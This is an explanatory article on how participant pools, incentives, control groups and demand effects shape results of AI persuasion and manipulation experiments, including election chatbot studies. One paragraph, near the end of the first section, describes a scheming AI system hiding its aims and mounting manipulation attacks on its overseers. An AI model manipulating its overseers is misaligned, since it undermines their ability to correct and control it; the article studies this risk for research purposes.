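# How participants and incentives affect the results of AI persuasion and manipulation tests

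## What a persuasion score measures and what can distort it

An AI persuasion test is an experiment that measures how much an exchange with an AI system changes what people believe or do. The systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the people are mostly members of the public who take online studies for pay. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has helped run some of the largest tests, and Google DeepMind publishes such results alongside its new models. A test usually produces one headline number per system, which depends on the system but also on who took part, what they already thought and what they stood to lose.

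The persuader is the AI system or person who tries to change someone's view or action, and the target is the person they try to influence (some papers write "persuadee"). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the target's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, while rational persuasion offers evidence that the target can weigh and reject. The paper also separates efficacy, how often manipulation succeeds, from propensity, how often a model attempts it. Researchers can count attempts from transcripts, but an attempt succeeds only if the target changes their mind, so the choice of targets affects every efficacy score.

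### The basic experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a large and fairly typical persuasion test. Each target rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Software then randomly assigned the target to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a text conversation with a human persuader, or a text chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. The third group was an active control, meaning a comparison group that also has a conversation, but on an unrelated subject. The persuasive conversations ran for a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, the target rated the same proposal again.

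The persuasive effect is a difference between two group averages:

*effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating after an unrelated conversation*

A higher rating means more agreement with the position the persuader argued for, and the result is in percentage points. The formula leaves out the first rating because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. Hackenburg and colleagues still used the first rating in a statistical model, which predicts each final rating from the first rating, the issue, the number of conversations the target had already had, and the assigned group. The effect is the part of the prediction that depends on the group, and the other terms reduce noise.

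The control group shows how much ratings change without persuasion. In an invented example, a group's average rating rises from 50 to 60 after talking to a persuader, while the control group's rises from 50 to 52 because people reconsider when asked the same question twice. A before-and-after comparison of the first group gives 10 points, but subtracting the control group's 2-point change leaves a persuasive effect of 8.

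The size of the score also depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that leaned the same way as the AI did, so their scores measure how much more persuasive a conversation is than one-sided reading. The cards worked unusually well on health topics, where the AI looked weakest, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the AI's weak results there. The same conversations would have scored differently if the control group had had an unrelated chat instead.

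An average also doesn't show how much the effect varied between people. An average effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one target in ten moved by 80 and the rest did not move. The difference matters when a decision rests with a single person, though it may matter little for public opinion.

### What the number belongs to

A persuasion score depends on the persuader, the target, the topic, the stake and the measure. Changing any of the last four can change the score even if the persuader's skill stays the same.

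A target's susceptibility is how far a given persuasion attempt moves them. It depends partly on temperament. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants reasoning questions with known answers, then had an AI argue for one answer or the other. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about "need for cognition", roughly a taste for effortful thinking, resisted best. Susceptibility also depends on circumstances, including what targets have been able to learn about the AI. An AI that was always wrong swayed participants 21% of the time when they saw the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they did not. Most persuasion studies give participants no chance to learn how reliable the AI is, because they meet it for the first time and only briefly. Jones and colleagues point out that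 this could bias results either way, since familiarity might build trust in real life or expose a bad adviser.

Topic and country also affect scores. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested was most effective on financial choices, less so on public policy and least on health, and its results in one domain did not predict its results in the others well. Results from India differed from British and American results in most comparisons.

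Stakes are what the target gains or loses by being persuaded. A participant who moves a slider from 40 to 55 gains and loses nothing. Researchers can raise the stakes with an incentive-compatible design, in which participants get the best outcome for themselves by answering or choosing according to their true preferences. For instance, they might let people keep a cash bonus or give some of it away. Even then the sums are small, and Akbulut and colleagues concede that no real-world harm depended on their participants' choices.

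The last of the five is the measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tracked six outcomes among the 8,412 people randomised in its first study and examined whether shifts in attitude went along with shifts in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as finding that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. If so, ranking systems by how far they move ratings may give a different order from ranking them by how many signatures or donations they obtain.

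*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity, a term from psychology, as the degree to which a test score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. The paper reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. One of its recommendations is to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". About a fifth of the benchmarks, for example, required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks on a reasoning test for bad formatting. Formatting is then a confound, meaning something other than the ability being tested that changes the score and can be mistaken for that ability. The paper suggests testing formatting skill separately and allowing for it.

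The largest potential confound in a persuasion test is a person, and people are hard to allow for. One classical check is convergent validity, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes as whether a new test agrees strongly with an established test of the same thing. Ratings and donations both look like tests of persuasiveness. If effects on the two are uncorrelated, it is doubtful that both measure a single quantity called "persuasiveness", and it is safer to report which outcome changed.

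### Which distortions cancel in a comparison with humans

Many studies compare the AI with a group of human persuaders, called a human baseline, so that they don't have to interpret the AI's score on its own. This helps, but the choice of people matters because it affects the size of the AI's lead. In the first of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the same AI beat randomly chosen crowd workers by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6.

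The comparison has one clean advantage, which follows from the formula. The AI's lead is its effect minus the human effect:

*lead = (AI average − control average) − (human average − control average) = AI average − human average*

If a study compares both kinds of persuader with the same control group, a strong or weak control changes each persuader's absolute effect but not the difference between them.

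Distortions that come from the targets are harder to remove. The two most important are a pool of participants who are more or less susceptible than the people one cares about, and a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. Guessing is often easy. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) knew in advance that they would have a persuasive dialogue with an AI and would report their beliefs repeatedly. Subtracting the change measured after an unrelated chat does not remove the demand effect, because people who have just discussed a neutral subject have little idea which answer the researcher wants.

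As a simple model, let *E* be the effect a persuader would have in some reference pool, *s* the susceptibility of the pool actually tested relative to that one, and *d* the demand effect in points. Then:

*measured effect = s × E + d*

The numbers in this example are invented. In the reference pool, the AI moves people by 14 points and humans move them by 8. A second pool is half as susceptible, so the effects fall to 7 and 4 points. A demand effect then adds 3 points to the score in every persuasive arm (an arm is a group participants are assigned to).

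| Invented case | AI effect | Human effect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pool | 14 | 8 | 6 | 1.75 |
| Pool half as susceptible | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Same pool, plus 3 points of demand | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1.43 |

If a human persuader scores 4 points and an AI scores 7, a more susceptible pool of participants multiplies both scores by the same factor. The ratio stays at 1.75, but the AI's lead in points looks larger than it would in other pools. Demand effects instead add the same amount to both scores. If they add 3 points, the AI still leads by 3, but the human score has risen by 75% and the AI score by 43%, so the AI's relative advantage looks smaller than it is.

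Three points is a plausible figure for the example. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated bounds on demand effects averaging 0.13 standard deviations across 11 classic tasks, which would be about 3 points if ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. Those tasks were not AI persuasion tests, so this gives only a sense of scale.

A reader cannot work out the top row from the bottom row alone. Scores of 10 and 7 fit equally well with a participant pool that has no demand effect, where the persuaders really do move people by 10 and 7. Separating these cases requires a further experimental arm, or an outcome that participants have a reason not to fake.

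Real data roughly fit the multiplying pattern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared the average AI condition they tested with an estimate for an AI optimized for persuasion in every available way. The effects were 9.4 and 15.9 points across all participants, and 15.2 and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed with the proposal. The ratio between the effects hardly changes (1.69 and 1.74), while the gap grows from 6.5 points to 11.3. Both persuaders are AI systems, so this is only a parallel to comparing AI with humans, but it shows how much a gap in points can depend on the mix of people in the sample.

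Demand effects cancel only if they are equally strong in both arms, and they may not be. If participants in the less susceptible pool feel 3 points of pressure when they think they are talking to an AI, but only 1 when they think they are talking to a human, the AI scores 10 and the human 5, and 2 of the 5 points of difference are an artefact. Hackenburg and colleagues guarded against this in their 2026 experiments by not telling targets which kind of partner they had, but targets may well have guessed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, targets rated it 7.5 points more human-like. These ratings don't show whether targets' suspicions changed what they thought the desired answer was.

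Two more distortions, limited room on the scale and dropout, fit neither pattern. A target who starts at 95 can move up by 5 points at most, so strong and weak persuaders get similar scores when the targets already agree. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among targets at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that lack of room may be part of the reason. For the opening round of the 2025 study, the researchers picked issues with moderate public support to limit this problem. Dropout distorts the score in a different way. If people who dislike a conversation leave before the second rating, those who remain are no longer a random group, and the resulting bias differs between arms whenever dropout does. Dropout after matching was 5% or less in all four of the 2026 experiments but uneven in two of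 them. The AI still led in calculations that allowed for selective dropout.

The ranking is the most reliable result of a comparison between persuaders, and it is much more reliable than the absolute size of their effects. The stronger persuader scores higher as long as demand effects are equal in both arms, the participants can be persuaded at all, and the scale leaves enough room for their answers to move.

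A scheming AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them, might try to persuade its overseers, the people who check or approve what it does. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) calls a system misaligned when it acts on its own in pursuit of a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. It defines a manipulation attack as such a system's attempt to sway employees towards decisions that benefit the system and harm them or the company. An overseer may know the system well, has a professional reason to doubt it, and could lose a good deal by giving in, none of which is true of a survey volunteer rating a housing policy. The overseer's *s* could be far below the volunteer's, or above it if months of useful help have built up trust. The chance that an overseer approves something harmful depends on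 this number, and a test showing that an AI out-argues debaters in front of volunteers does not measure it.

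## Opinion surveys: who takes part and whose views move

Much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from political opinion surveys of paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a very large one in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Their three experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses. They recruited and paid participants through Prolific, a website for online studies. Counted by Prolific account, 42,357 people gave those responses, or about 1.8 each.

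Participants had to complete two turns of conversation (a turn is a message and its reply) to earn a fixed fee, and could then leave. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. A month later, participants who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o model still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues mainly wanted to know what makes an AI persuasive, so they varied the model, its training and its instructions. The table compares the gains from some of those changes with the gain from counting only participants who initially disagreed with the proposal.

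| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Counting only participants who initially disagreed | 5.8 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 2.9 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the AI information about the participant | 0.4 |

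Selecting participants who initially disagree adds more than any one of these changes to the AI, and only slightly less than the 6.5 points gained by combining the best model, training and instructions. Two laboratories could therefore test the same AI in the same way and publish quite different numbers because one happened to recruit more people who disagreed at the start.

Giving the AI personal information about participants increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point. Depending on the experiment, this information included the participant's first rating and written reasons, and sometimes their age, party and ideology. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which different people respond to much the same arguments. Even if the same argument works best for everyone, it might still move some people much further than others.

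### Presidential candidates and a ballot measure

Opinions about a famous politician should be harder to shift than opinions about a policy that few people have thought about. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested both in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 American election, they recruited 2,306 US citizens (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*) and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. They repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections. In another experiment, 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

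The American conversations took about six minutes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that they moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points towards Trump, and that the average shifts in the other experiments were about 10 points or more. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day.

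| Experiment | Shift in ratings (points) | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.9 towards Harris, over 2 towards Trump | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | about 10 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | about 10 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | about 10 to 14 | no candidates |

The pattern fits the idea that fixed views move less. One referee in the paper's *Peer Review File* calls presidential nominees some of the best-known figures in politics, and adds that people often assume opinions about Trump are relatively hard to change. The most useful comparison is between the two American experiments, because the electorate, the party system and the people who sign up for surveys also differ between countries. Even this comparison is limited, because the ballot experiment was small and used a different rating question.

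The Polish results don't support the idea that fame alone makes opinions of a candidate hard to move. Polish voters already knew Rafał Trzaskowski well, as he had been runner-up in the 2020 presidential election, but the chatbots still shifted votes towards him by 9.5 points. The estimate for his less familiar rival, Karol Nawrocki, was lower, though the difference may be chance because the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (4.5 to 14.4 points for Trzaskowski, 2.2 to 10.3 for Nawrocki).

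The vote figures are also not directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points, because they are differences between people who talked to a chatbot for one candidate and people who talked to a chatbot for the opponent. If each chatbot moves voters toward its own candidate, the difference between the groups is the sum of the two effects. The before-and-after changes in the American experiment were smaller. The share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one.

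### Room to move, conviction and knowledge

The clearest example of how a limited scale affects scores is the question about how likely people were to vote. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the median American had already answered 100% before the conversation. Among Harris supporters who had answered less than that, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 5.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. Among Harris supporters who had started at 100%, the difference was only 0.5 points. The split was similar among Trump supporters, at 4.0 points against 0.8. A chatbot may have made people in the 100% group more determined to vote, but the scale could not record an increase.

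The Canadian results show how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Carney supporters who started below 100% rose by 5.4 points after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, while those who started at 100% fell by 1.2. This pattern can appear without any persuasion, because someone at 100% can only stay there or go down, and people whose first answer was unusually low tend to give a higher one the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The fall therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot discouraged committed voters. The American figures avoid the problem because they compare randomly assigned groups after the conversation.

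Hackenburg and colleagues chose moderately supported issues for their opening round in 2025. For later rounds, they drew on a list of polling topics and removed any that referred directly to individual people. Their average of 9.4 points therefore applies to policy positions and can't be assumed to hold for feelings about a party leader.

A survey answer shows a person's position more clearly than how strongly they hold it. Someone who answers 50, the midpoint of the scale, may see strong arguments on both sides or may never have thought about the question, and only the second person is likely to be easy to persuade. Another referee in the *Peer Review File* noted that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing, and asked Lin and colleagues to look separately at people who crossed the midpoint.

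Whether opponents are harder to move also depends on the question asked. The American chatbots mostly changed candidate preference among the other candidate's supporters and the likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters. Opponents and supporters moved by similar amounts when asked how they would vote that day, which Lin and colleagues suggest was the combined result of the other two effects. A study that asked only one of these questions would give a partial answer about who is susceptible.

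People's prior knowledge matters if AI persuades them largely by giving them information. British data from 2025 suggest that it does. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between their experimental conditions. In Canada, Lin and colleagues instructed some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Support for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot, but by only 2.5 points after a conversation with the version told to avoid facts. They found no significant drop of this kind for Mark Carney.

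Prior knowledge could make people either harder or easier to persuade. If people change their views mainly because they learn new information, those who already know the arguments should change theirs less. An expert might also notice a false claim that a novice would accept. On the other hand, a well-informed person may understand a new argument better and take it more seriously. The 2026 British experiments measured prior knowledge, but their published comparison addresses a slightly different question.

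### AI's lead is not the same as susceptibility to AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 whether any of 14 characteristics of the targets changed AI's lead over human persuaders. Two did after they corrected for multiple tests. The lead fell from 8.7 to 3.7 points as targets' prior agreement rose, and it was 7.0 points among targets who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. They also used the characteristics to sort targets into 49 overlapping demographic, political and psychological groups. AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

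All of these numbers are differences between AI's effect and humans' effect, and the same difference can occur at very different levels of susceptibility. For example, AI's measured lead was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 among better informed people. In one hypothetical case, AI moves both groups by 14 points, while humans move the less informed by 7.0 and the better informed by 8.6. This produces the measured leads, and knowledge gives no protection against AI. The leads are the same if AI moves the less informed by 14 points and the better informed by 10.8, while humans move them by 7.0 and 5.4, but in that case knowledge protects people against both AI and human persuaders.

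The second set of numbers is based on the simple model in which a target's susceptibility multiplies every persuader's effect. If the model is right, the 2026 leads imply that less informed targets would be 1.3 times as susceptible as better informed ones, and people with low prior agreement about 2.4 times as susceptible as people with high agreement. The leads alone aren't enough to test the model, which requires comparing AI with the control group separately for each type of target.

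The same caution applies to the 45 groups. They are good evidence that AI's advantage over human persuaders doesn't come from one unusual kind of participant, but they don't show that AI moves every group by a similar amount. A group that is hard to persuade and a group that is easy to persuade could both show a small gap between AI and humans.

In the one result Hackenburg and colleagues report about targets changing their minds, 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the class of persuader. These percentages don't strictly measure persuasion, because some opponents would have crossed the midpoint even after a chat about an unrelated subject. They also depend on where opponents started, since someone at 45 has to move much less to cross the midpoint than someone at 5.

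The 2025 effects are better evidence on susceptibility because they compare AI with a control group. The effect was 15.2 points among initial opponents and 9.4 points among participants overall. People who disagree with a British policy proposal are therefore quite easy to move, at least in the short term and as measured on a slider. However, "initial opponents" includes people who leaned only slightly against a transport policy ten minutes earlier, and they have little in common with a Trump supporter who hears the case for Harris.

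### Paid volunteers and repeat participants

Participants selected themselves by joining a survey website, picking a study and agreeing to take part. The pay was about £12 an hour. In 2025 the consent form told them that they might talk to an AI, and they had to pass a short writing test. In 2026 a language model graded their answers to a screening question, and the researchers excluded people who seemed unengaged. Each step favours people who are willing to read and type at length about politics.

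In the *Peer Review File*, a referee argued that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, particularly if they are already on a survey platform and expect to complete a task. Distraction, cynicism or reluctance might weaken the effect elsewhere. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt into these conversations may respond differently. Experienced survey-takers could also be harder to persuade if they have grown tired of being argued with, but the main worry is that volunteers are unusually receptive.

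Reweighting the data solves only part of this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their 2025 sample to match the British census on age, sex and education, and the main results hardly changed, so they can't be explained by, for example, too many young graduates in the sample. But the adjustment uses older Prolific members to represent all older people, including those who would never join Prolific. If older people who join differ from those who don't in how open they are to argument, weighting by age won't reveal it.

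Their better defence is that earlier research found a strong correlation between effects in samples of online workers and effects in nationally representative samples. They conclude only that the relative effects of different treatments probably carry over, even if the absolute sizes don't. That gives little support to a claim that AI would move the British public by 9.4 points. Nationally representative surveys also include only people who agreed to take part, so even results that matched them perfectly would leave out everyone who refuses.

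Low dropout can make a study's sample look more representative than it is. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left the 2025 experiments after assignment and before their final rating. That is too few to have distorted the averages much, and the key results stayed the same when the dropouts were given their original rating as their final one, as if the conversation had not moved them. But these figures exclude people who saw the advertisement for the study and scrolled past, who are probably a far larger group.

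The 16,088 conversations in the three attitude experiments of 2026 came from only 4,055 targets, almost four per person. By the third or fourth session, a participant knows the format and may have a good idea of what the study is about. Hackenburg and colleagues limited the overlap by giving people a different issue each time within a study. They also found that AI was already more persuasive than humans in the targets' first session, so practice doesn't explain its lead. Experienced targets may still move more or less than newcomers in absolute terms, which would affect how far the averages apply to someone who meets a persuasive AI for the first time.

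Some participants may have a language model write their answers, which saves time and lets a person who runs several accounts earn more. A writing test catches people who type nonsense, but a chatbot can pass it easily. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the 2026 conversations. This blocks the easiest method, but participants could still retype the text or use software that operates the keyboard. The 2025 paper cites research from 2022 and 2024 in which Prolific did better than other platforms on participant quality, but AI agents that can use a web browser were not yet widely available then.

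Such answers could raise or lower a persuasion score. Suppose that real people move by 10 points and that software answers for one participant in ten. If the software gives the same rating before and after the conversation, the measured effect falls to 9 points. If it agrees with the argument and changes its rating by 30 points, the measured effect rises to 12. Random assignment spreads the fake participants evenly across the groups, so they are unlikely to reverse a ranking of persuaders, but they add to the uncertainty about how large the effects are.

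### Attention that the study pays for

A survey also ensures the target's attention, which persuaders elsewhere have to get for themselves. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) builds on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, in which a voter has to receive the message first. Persuasion surveys measure acceptance among people who are certain to receive the message. That may be realistic for an overseer who has to read an AI system's output as part of the job, but it is a large assumption for a political campaign.

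In their first experiment, with 5,198 people from Prolific, Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. Support was about 13 points higher than in a comparison group immediately afterwards and about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policies, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as the chatbot. By contrast, David Rand, a corresponding author on the voter study, told Scientific American that the shift in its American experiment was substantially bigger than would be expected from traditional campaign ads. The results don't strictly conflict, because Chen and colleagues tested policies rather than candidates, but they found no general advantage for chatbots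 when participants in every group had to pay attention.

Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people to talk to the chatbot outside a survey, using advertisements on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that offered $1 for a conversation. The advertisements reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two statements, a rate of 0.9%. If each of those conversations had the lasting 5-point effect from the survey, the average effect across everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 points. Even that may be too high, because a comparison of transcripts found that the people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people from Meta.

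There is some evidence that people will talk to a persuasive AI for longer than they have to. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, which Hackenburg and colleagues read as a sign of real engagement. But the participants had already set aside time for a study, and the researchers doubt that people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside one. Hackenburg and colleagues added in 2026 that exposure varies far more across digital content than the persuasiveness of each exposure does, so in mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how convincing the message is.

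The price of attention can reverse a comparison between methods. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per additional vote, depending on how it recruited people, against $100 for video advertisements. To get the video figure, they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. As a deliberately cautious assumption they used 1% for the video, while they assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With a cost of 5 cents for each viewing and a survey effect of 5 percentage points, the two assumptions for the video give:

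*at 1%: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per vote*

*at 14%: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per vote*

By the experts' median estimate, the video is several times cheaper than the chatbot. The difference would be larger if the chatbot had less effect outside the survey.

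## Tests for answers given to please the researcher

Everyone in these surveys agreed to help with a study, and some may raise their second rating because they think the researchers want them to. Concern about such demand effects goes back to Martin Orne's 1962 criticism of psychology experiments. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) summarises Orne's argument that participants try to be "good subjects" who use the recruitment notice, the study materials and any contact with the researchers to work out what the researchers expect, and then behave in a way that would confirm it. Daniel Zizzo's 2010 review, which de Quidt and colleagues cite, discusses possible motives, including social pressure from the researcher and treating the researcher's apparent wishes as a guide to appropriate behaviour.

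A demand effect therefore needs both a guess about the aim and a wish to help. De Quidt and colleagues put this into a simple model:

*pull on the answer = wish to please × belief about the aim*

The belief runs from −1, when the participant is certain the researchers want a low answer, to +1, when the participant is certain the researchers want a high one. The pull is zero if the participant has no idea what the researchers want or doesn't care.

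How much participants agree about what the researchers want depends on the task. De Quidt and colleagues asked participants who had received no hints to guess which result the researchers wanted. Of those earning a bonus for pressing keys quickly, 89% guessed high effort, but only 53% of those deciding how much to put into a risky investment guessed a high amount. Participants' attempts to please the researchers mostly cancel out in the average when guesses split evenly, but shift the average when nearly everyone guesses the same way.

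A persuasion test looks more like the key-pressing task. The target spends several minutes with a partner who openly argues for one side, and then sees the same agreement scale again, which suggests that the researchers are looking for a change. In Mummolo and Peterson's political experiments, by contrast, each participant saw one version of the materials and had to imagine the others. Only 33% of those without a hint picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Mummolo and Peterson quote Zizzo's warning that a sequence of tasks can itself reveal the aim. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask targets whether their partner was human, partly out of a related worry that the question could affect later conversations.

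### Pushing answers in both directions

De Quidt and colleagues measured demand effects by creating them on purpose. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, they told some people that they expected high answers and others that they expected low ones. A typical message began, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more". The wording was truthful because the researchers did expect more from people who read it. A stronger version told people, "You will do us a favor if you" invest more, or less, than normal.

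If the messages push harder than any hints already in the study, the answer people would give without a demand effect lies between the two group averages. With the expectation message, the averages were 0.13 standard deviations apart across the 11 tasks, and in most tasks the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With the favour message, they were 0.6 standard deviations apart, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. These figures measure the full distance between the groups, so they give only an upper limit on the size of the demand effect.

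The method fails if many people do the opposite of what the researchers ask. To check, de Quidt and colleagues had 999 people do a task twice, first with no message and then with a favour message. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way. The method also assumes that the messages influence people more than the hints already in the study, which nobody can check directly.

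The key-pressing task shows how the bounds work for a comparison between two groups. Participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes and scored one point per pair. Some received a cent for every 100 points and others received no bonus. The average scores, rounded, were:

| Favour message | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Work harder | 1,620 | 1,970 |
| None | 1,360 | 1,900 |
| Work less hard | 1,020 | 1,800 |

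Without a message, the bonus raised the score by 540. For the lower bound, de Quidt and colleagues compared people who had a bonus and a request to slack off with people who had no bonus and a request to work harder. For the upper bound, they did the reverse:

*lower bound = 1,800 − 1,620 = 180*

*upper bound = 1,970 − 1,020 = 950*

The bonus therefore increased effort even under these extreme assumptions, but its effect could be anywhere from a third of the measured size to nearly twice it. With the milder expectation message, the bounds were much closer together, at about 530 and 590.

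The favour message moved people without a bonus by 600 points and people with one by only 170, which suggests that a reward for something else can weaken the wish to please. But in three other tasks, people responded about as strongly to the favour message when up to about a dollar was at stake as when the choice was hypothetical. Real money is therefore only a partial remedy for demand effects.

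### Revealing the hypothesis and paying people to confirm it

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changes the result of a political survey experiment. They replicated five published designs with more than 12,000 participants, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the survey company Qualtrics. The experiments asked about:

- a white supremacist rally, described with or without a reference to free speech
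- a choice between news stories from friendly or hostile outlets
- the use of force against a country that was or wasn't a democracy
- welfare for a claimant who was either unlucky or lazy
- a job applicant with a stereotypically white or African American name.

Random groups of participants received no hint about the hypothesis, a vague hint or a plain statement of it. In one survey, some people read that the researchers expected the usual result, and others read that the researchers expected the opposite. Later surveys added a group of people who would receive an extra $0.25 if their answers supported the hypothesis.

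The hints helped more people name the hypothesis. In the first survey, stating it plainly raised the share who could name it by 14 to 19 percentage points. But people who knew the hypothesis didn't confirm it any more strongly. The only borderline result was in the opposite direction, and it didn't recur when Mummolo and Peterson repeated the news experiment.

On Mechanical Turk, offering participants a bonus increased the effect of describing a country as a democracy by 14 percentage points. It also increased the effect of describing a claimant as lazy by about 5 points, though that result was borderline significant. In the Qualtrics samples, the bonus made no detectable difference, perhaps because fewer participants there had taken in the hypothesis.

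These comparisons would miss a demand effect already present among people who had worked out the aim themselves. Mummolo and Peterson therefore checked whether participants who had guessed the hypothesis of one experiment without help showed larger effects in the next. These participants' effects were 6 percentage points larger, but the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it would inflate an average effect of 18 points to about 21.

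### Why both results can be true

When people simply learned what the researchers expected, de Quidt and colleagues found small changes in their responses, and Mummolo and Peterson found none they could detect. Responses changed more when the researchers asked for a favour or, in some samples, offered money. In de Quidt and colleagues' checks, the expectation and favour messages changed people's beliefs about the aim by similar amounts, but the favour message changed behaviour more than four times as much, so having a reason to act on the aim seems to matter more than knowing it.

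De Quidt and colleagues mainly measured how far a message shifts the average answer, while Mummolo and Peterson measured how far it changes the difference between two groups. If a message raises every answer by 3 points, the average rises by 3 but the difference between groups stays the same. Participants can also obey a request to give more money more easily than they can help confirm a hypothesis about two groups when they have seen only one group's materials.

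A persuasion test combines the riskier features of both studies, because the helpful answer is obvious, as in de Quidt and colleagues' tasks, and only one of the groups being compared has heard the argument. Mummolo and Peterson's null result is therefore less reassuring for persuasion research than for the experiments they replicated. They also point out that online surveys remove the personal contact through which laboratory researchers reveal which answers they want. A chatbot that argues with participants restores some of that contact, although participants may be trying to please the chatbot rather than the researcher. This difference matters because a persuader outside a study could also benefit from people's wish to be agreeable.

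These experiments are a limited guide to other settings. The World Bank's blog post *more experimenter demand effects* notes that the payouts were trivial and that the participants never met the researchers or expected to deal with them again. The post contrasts this with field trials of cash or business grants, where people may think their answers affect future payments. Volunteers in persuasion tests fall somewhere in between, since the sums are small but many of them come back for several sessions.

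### What the control group and the first question do

Subtracting the control group's change removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as second thoughts about the issue or tiredness after a conversation, but not any pressure to agree with the persuader.

Random assignment doesn't stop participants' attempts to please the researcher from biasing the results. In an example from de Quidt and colleagues, people would naturally give away $4 of $10 in either version of a game. But they give $5 in the version where they guess that the researcher wants generosity, and nothing in the version where they guess that the researcher wants selfishness. The measured effect is $5, all of it caused by these guesses.

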